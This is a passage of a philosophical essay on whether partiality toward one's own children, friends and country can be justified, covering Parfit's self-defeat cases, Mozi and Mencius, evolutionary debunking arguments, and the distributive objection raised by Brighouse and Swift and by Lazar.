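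This can also happen on a larger scale. Suppose 200 parents can drive their children to school or let them walk. Driving gives a parent's own child 3 units of comfort and safety, but each car takes 0.05 units from every child through danger and fumes. If all 200 parents drive, each child gains 3 units and loses 10.

How badly partial parents can defeat themselves depends on how partial they are. Let *a* be the benefit a parent can give her own child, *b* the benefit she could give others instead, and *w* the weight of her own child's good. The problem arises only when:

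*a* < *b* < *w* × *a*

Each child then loses *b* − *a*, which is less than (*w* − 1) × *a*. In the Parent's Dilemma, where *a* is 5, each child can lose at most 5 units with a weight of 2, and the loss is 3. In the school case, a parent who drives gives her own child a net gain of 2.95, while the other 199 children lose a total of 9.95. She would drive only if her weight were above about 3.4. Moderate partialists therefore avoid the worst cases, but people whose spending implies a weight of 68 do not.

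Parfit considered revising common-sense morality to deal with these cases. The smallest revision would forbid parents to favour their own children when it would be better for everyone's children if no parent did, provided enough other parents can be expected to cooperate. *The Special Obligations Objection* suggests that this revision looks ad hoc if partiality is basic, but makes sense if partiality is justified only by its usefulness.

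A partialist can reply that Nadia has a partial reason to want the revision, because her son will get 8 instead of 5. This is true while she is deciding whether to make a deal with Owen. But once she expects Owen to keep the deal, she should break it if she considers only her son, because her son would then get 13. She needs another reason to cooperate, such as fairness to Owen. Most partialists can supply one, because they believe in fairness and promises as well as duties to children. They still need an extra principle to reach a result that the impartialist reaches with her ordinary one.

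One could also deny that Nadia and Owen have failed. Parfit describes moral theories as giving people aims, but Hammerton interprets the rule about one's own children as requiring each agent to *act such that* she cares for them. Nadia and Owen both do this, so on that reading the rule is not self-defeating. It seems odd, though, for a mother to be satisfied that she did her part when her son could easily have had more, since presumably she wants him to do well.

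Hammerton defends agent-relative theories more broadly by arguing that they fit common-sense morality at least as well as their rivals. He treats common sense as an important but fallible test, and he leaves open whether the consequentialist theory that fits it best is the best one. So his defence might show that partialism is coherent and familiar without showing that Parfit was wrong to want something better.

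### Mozi's caretaker

The Chinese philosopher Mozi had made a similar argument in the fifth century BC. He advocated *jian ai*, or impartial care, which meant caring for other people's families as one does for one's own. He imagined a man leaving for war, unsure whether he will return, who must entrust his parents, wife and children to one of two men. One looks after his friends' families as if they were his own, and the other does not. Mozi thought everyone would choose the impartial man, even those who argue against impartial care.

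Like Parfit, Mozi tried to show that people who love their own families have reason to want others to be impartial. In his example, a soldier must leave his family with either an impartial caretaker or one who favors his own family and friends. But the soldier would do better with a friend who was partial to the soldier himself and would feed the soldier's children before a stranger's if food ran short. A strictly impartial caretaker would take the food to the hungriest children in the city. Even if the soldier does prefer an impartial caretaker, his preference may only reflect what he wants from other people.

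Mozi replied to that last point that people tend to return what they receive. A son who wants others to care for his parents should begin by caring for theirs. This is plausible in a village, but it gives a person little reason to help someone who will never be able to help her family.

Mencius, who defended Confucius's teachings in the fourth century BC, accused Mozi of in effect denying the special claims of fathers. When a follower of Mozi told him that we should love everyone equally, though we begin with our parents, Mencius asked whether the man really believed that people love a neighbour's baby as much as a brother's child. Mencius thought that people learn to care for others by extending the care they already feel for their family. He advised a king to treat the old people in his own family properly, and then to treat those in other families the same way.

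If Mencius is only describing how concern develops, a utilitarian can agree, as Godwin eventually did. Mencius's more controversial idea is that the extended concern *should* remain weaker than the original. He supports this mainly by appealing to what people naturally feel, and some modern impartialists distrust that sort of appeal.

### Whether evolution undermines the belief in partiality

Natural selection would have made parents partial whether or not partiality is justified. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when:

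*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. The relatedness *r* is ½ for a child and ⅛ for a first cousin. Parents who didn't care especially about their own children would have left fewer descendants, so nearly all of us descend from parents who did. Judgements in the hospital experiment followed the same order, with children first, then cousins, then strangers.

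Sidgwick thought that reason supports both self-interest and universal benevolence, and that he could not show which should prevail. In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains why we believe we have reasons to favour ourselves and our kin, so the strength of these beliefs is poor evidence that they are true. In their view, evolution does not explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, since people who acted on it would have had fewer surviving children. They conclude that we hold this belief because we are able to reason.

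Many people love adopted children and old friends as much as blood relatives, but this does not help the partialist much, because evolution can explain these attachments too. Parents who bonded with whatever baby they were looking after would nearly always have been raising their own, and friends who helped each other would both have done better.

Guy Kahane gave a stronger reply in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). Evolution also explains why we think pain is bad, since animals that didn't mind injury died young. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit partiality, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad, which would leave universal benevolence with nothing to promote. If the belief about suffering can be defended, the partialist may be able to defend her belief in the same way.

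A utilitarian's best way to break this tie seems to be to say that we know pain is bad simply by feeling it, whereas nobody feels her child's special claim as directly. But I mainly learn from a toothache that *my* pain is bad, and I still have to reason my way to the view that a stranger's is equally bad. A partialist may accept all this reasoning and say that her child's claim is an additional one. She and the utilitarian are then arguing about reasons again, and the history of their instincts has done little to settle the matter.

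*The Special Obligations Objection* offers another explanation of the belief that special obligations are basic, one that doesn't depend on evolution. People may rightly think that society should encourage these obligations and wrongly infer that they are basic. This probably happens, but the opposite mistake is also possible. Judges and officials have to be impartial at work, and someone might wrongly conclude from this that morality is impartial throughout.

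### Five other children or a billion

Few partialists think that a parent should save her own child if a billion other children would die as a result. But if she may save her child over one other child and not over a billion, her permission must run out at some number. *The Special Obligations Objection* asks what makes that number special. The view that no number is enough avoids this question, as does the view that every life counts equally, which puts the limit at one. The paper argues that we should accept the second view because the first is incredible.

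One reply is that the boundary is vague. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but some men are plainly bald and others plainly aren't. Likewise, a parent's special concern might clearly justify saving her child instead of two other people, but clearly not instead of a thousand. For many numbers in between, there may be no definite answer, or there may be one that nobody can know.

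Vagueness does explain why we can't name exactly how many other lives would outweigh a child's for a parent. The parent's reason to save the others also grows steadily with their number, so nothing dramatic happens at the point where it outweighs her reason to save her child. If she gives her child's life a weight of 6, her reason to save the child is somewhat stronger than her reason to save five others and somewhat weaker than her reason to save seven.

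Vagueness doesn't explain why the boundary lies in one region rather than another. Partialists who put it somewhere between 3 and 20 need a reply to those who put it between 300 and 2,000. A utilitarian who recommends partial habits for their usefulness can simply draw the line wherever it does the most good, but someone who treats partiality as basic can't use this method.

Someone who treats partiality as basic can say a little about what form the extra weight should take. Suppose that being someone's parent added a fixed amount to the case for helping him, large enough to outweigh four strangers' lives. The same amount would then make sparing the child a bruise outweigh saving a stranger's life, which Parfit rightly says nobody believes. Multiplying the weight of the child's needs avoids this result, because five times the weight of a bruise is still very little. This supports Löschke's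 suggestion that the relationship strengthens the reasons the child's needs already give, but it does not settle how large the multiplier should be.

Other theories also contain weights that nobody can derive from anything else. Railton, for example, has to decide how much happiness a friendship is worth. If unexplained weights refute partialism, they also refute most of its rivals, including many impartial ones. But a weight of 1 has an obvious rationale when we are comparing *people*, and any other number needs defending. The arbitrariness objection is therefore a reason to keep the extra weight small, and perhaps to feel less sure of it. The objection is much stronger against the weights implied by what well-off parents spend, as Singer's critique of luxuries suggests.

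### Advantages for people who already have them

Partiality also affects people outside the relationship. In *Legitimate Parental Partiality* (2009), Brighouse and Swift quote Scheffler's statement of the "distributive objection", that special responsibilities increase people's claims on their own friends and associates while "weakening the claims that other people have on them". As Brighouse and Swift put it, people in good relationships benefit twice, from the relationship itself and from having first call on each other's help.

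Suppose that each of three well-off people has 8 units of help to give and each of three poor people has 2.

| Arrangement | Each well-off person receives | Each poor person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares equally among the other five | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Each group of three shares only among itself | 8 | 2 |

The total is 30 units either way, but when the well-off become friends and favour one another, they gain 3.6 units each, and the poor lose the same amount without having agreed to anything. Marilyn Friedman argued in *The Practice of Partiality* (1991) that a custom of looking after one's own does little for people whose families have almost nothing, however devoted those families are.

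Utilitarians will care about this objection because a unit of help usually does more good for someone who has less, but the objection doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Scheffler presents it as a problem of unfairness, and someone who thinks that partiality is basic may take it seriously too. John Rawls noticed that even fair competition for jobs leaves children with unequal chances because their families differ, and asked, "Is the family to be abolished then?" He thought that equal opportunity, taken by itself, pointed toward abolition, but that his other principles made the question less urgent.

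Brighouse and Swift think that philosophers have made the conflict between parental partiality and equal opportunity look worse than it is by talking about partiality in general. They ask which kinds of partiality parents and children need in order to have the relationship that makes family life valuable. Parents must be free to read bedtime stories to their children, although this may give them an advantage at school. They do not need to be free to buy an elite private education, because a family can be close and loving without it. Brighouse and Swift would rather live in a society with plenty of family life and unequal opportunities than in one with fair opportunities and no families. But we can have most of what matters about families without most of the inequality they now cause.

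Parents may also express their love by promoting their children's interests in general, for example by leaving them property. Brighouse and Swift accept that such gifts can sometimes help to sustain a family relationship, but consider them less important than intimacy itself. They add that even when parents should be free to make a gift, the state may tax it or weaken its connection with other advantages. For instance, a government could let parents help with homework while reducing the effect of exam results on income.

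One reply to the distributive objection treats family relationships as goods that a just society should distribute. If growing up with a loving parent is so valuable, it is valuable for everybody, including children who lack one. Arash Abizadeh and Pablo Gilabert similarly argue that special relationships create a general duty to help everyone have the means to form them. This answers part of the objection, since partialists can fight unequal access to partiality without giving it up.

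Brighouse and Swift's account identifies what is worth protecting in a family but leaves open how much of it a parent may provide while others starve, which depends on how demanding our general duties are. They say that in a world where some people lack what they need to survive, much of the time and energy that affluent parents spend on their children may be "illegitimate self-indulgence". They suggest that this might be true even of the intimate activities they value most.

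Seth Lazar's model of special duties in *A Liberal Defence of (Some) Duties to Compatriots* could also limit the problem. Lazar developed it to answer another objection Scheffler discusses, that duties we never chose restrict our freedom unfairly. He thinks we can justify such a duty by showing that the relationship is valuable in itself, that it could not exist in the world as it is unless people recognised the duty, and that the relationship's value outweighs the burdens of the duty. For example, a father has to protect his daughter from people who would harm her, because in our world he could not be much of a father otherwise.

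The same test would exclude many privileges that people claim in the name of loyalty. A father could have a good relationship with his daughter without getting her an internship at his firm, so on this model the relationship gives him no duty to get her one. But Lazar counts only the burden on the person who has the duty. To answer the distributive objection, we would also have to count what outsiders lose, and a valuable friendship might then fail the test if protecting it left others badly off.

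### From family to nation

People who defend loyalty to a country often take loyalty to a family for granted and argue by analogy. Brighouse and Swift reject this argument because what parents may do for their children depends on what is distinctive about being a parent. Most citizens will never meet, so they lack the close relationship that parents have with their children. Someone could therefore believe that partiality towards friends is basic and still agree with Goodin that putting compatriots first is often wrong.

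Lazar does find value in sharing a country. He thinks liberal citizens are people who do justice to one another through common institutions. When the courts punish someone who attacked me, or my fellow citizens pay taxes so that I can get by, they show that I matter as much as anyone else. He thinks the sense of dignity this gives me is valuable in itself, and that citizens therefore have a special duty to protect and improve the institutions that provide it. This duty could require them to vote, resist corrupt politicians, and perhaps fight in a war.

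Lazar denies that citizens have a general duty to put compatriots first. If citizenship consists in doing justice to fellow citizens, it would be circular to say that we owe justice only to them because of the value of citizenship. And the relationship does not require favouring compatriots beyond what justice demands. Someone who sends $100 to flood victims abroad rather than to slightly less needy victims at home does not weaken her country's courts or elections. Nationalists such as David Miller can reply that a nation also has a shared heritage and fellow feeling, which may support stronger duties. Lazar doubts that these are important enough to limit the demands of justice.

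The impartialists of Godwin's time also worried that national loyalty distorts judgment. In *Discourse on the Love of Our Country* (1790), the dissenting minister Richard Price observed that we tend to overvalue our friends, our country and everything else connected with us. He asked people to love their country without believing that it was better than others. Godwin was harsher, complaining that patriots rejoiced when thousands of foreigners lay dead. A partialist can agree with both of them, because giving my own country more weight does not entitle me to misjudge the facts, let alone to treat the deaths of foreigners as a good thing.

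In January 2025 the US Vice President, JD Vance, appealed to *ordo amoris* ("the order of love") to defend putting family, neighbours and fellow citizens before the rest of the world. The idea comes from Augustine, and Thomas Aquinas developed it. In February Pope Francis replied in a letter to American bishops that Christian love does not spread outwards in circles from one's own interests, and that the true order of love is the one in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helped a foreigner he found by the road. Aquinas thought we should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before our father, if our father's need is less urgent.
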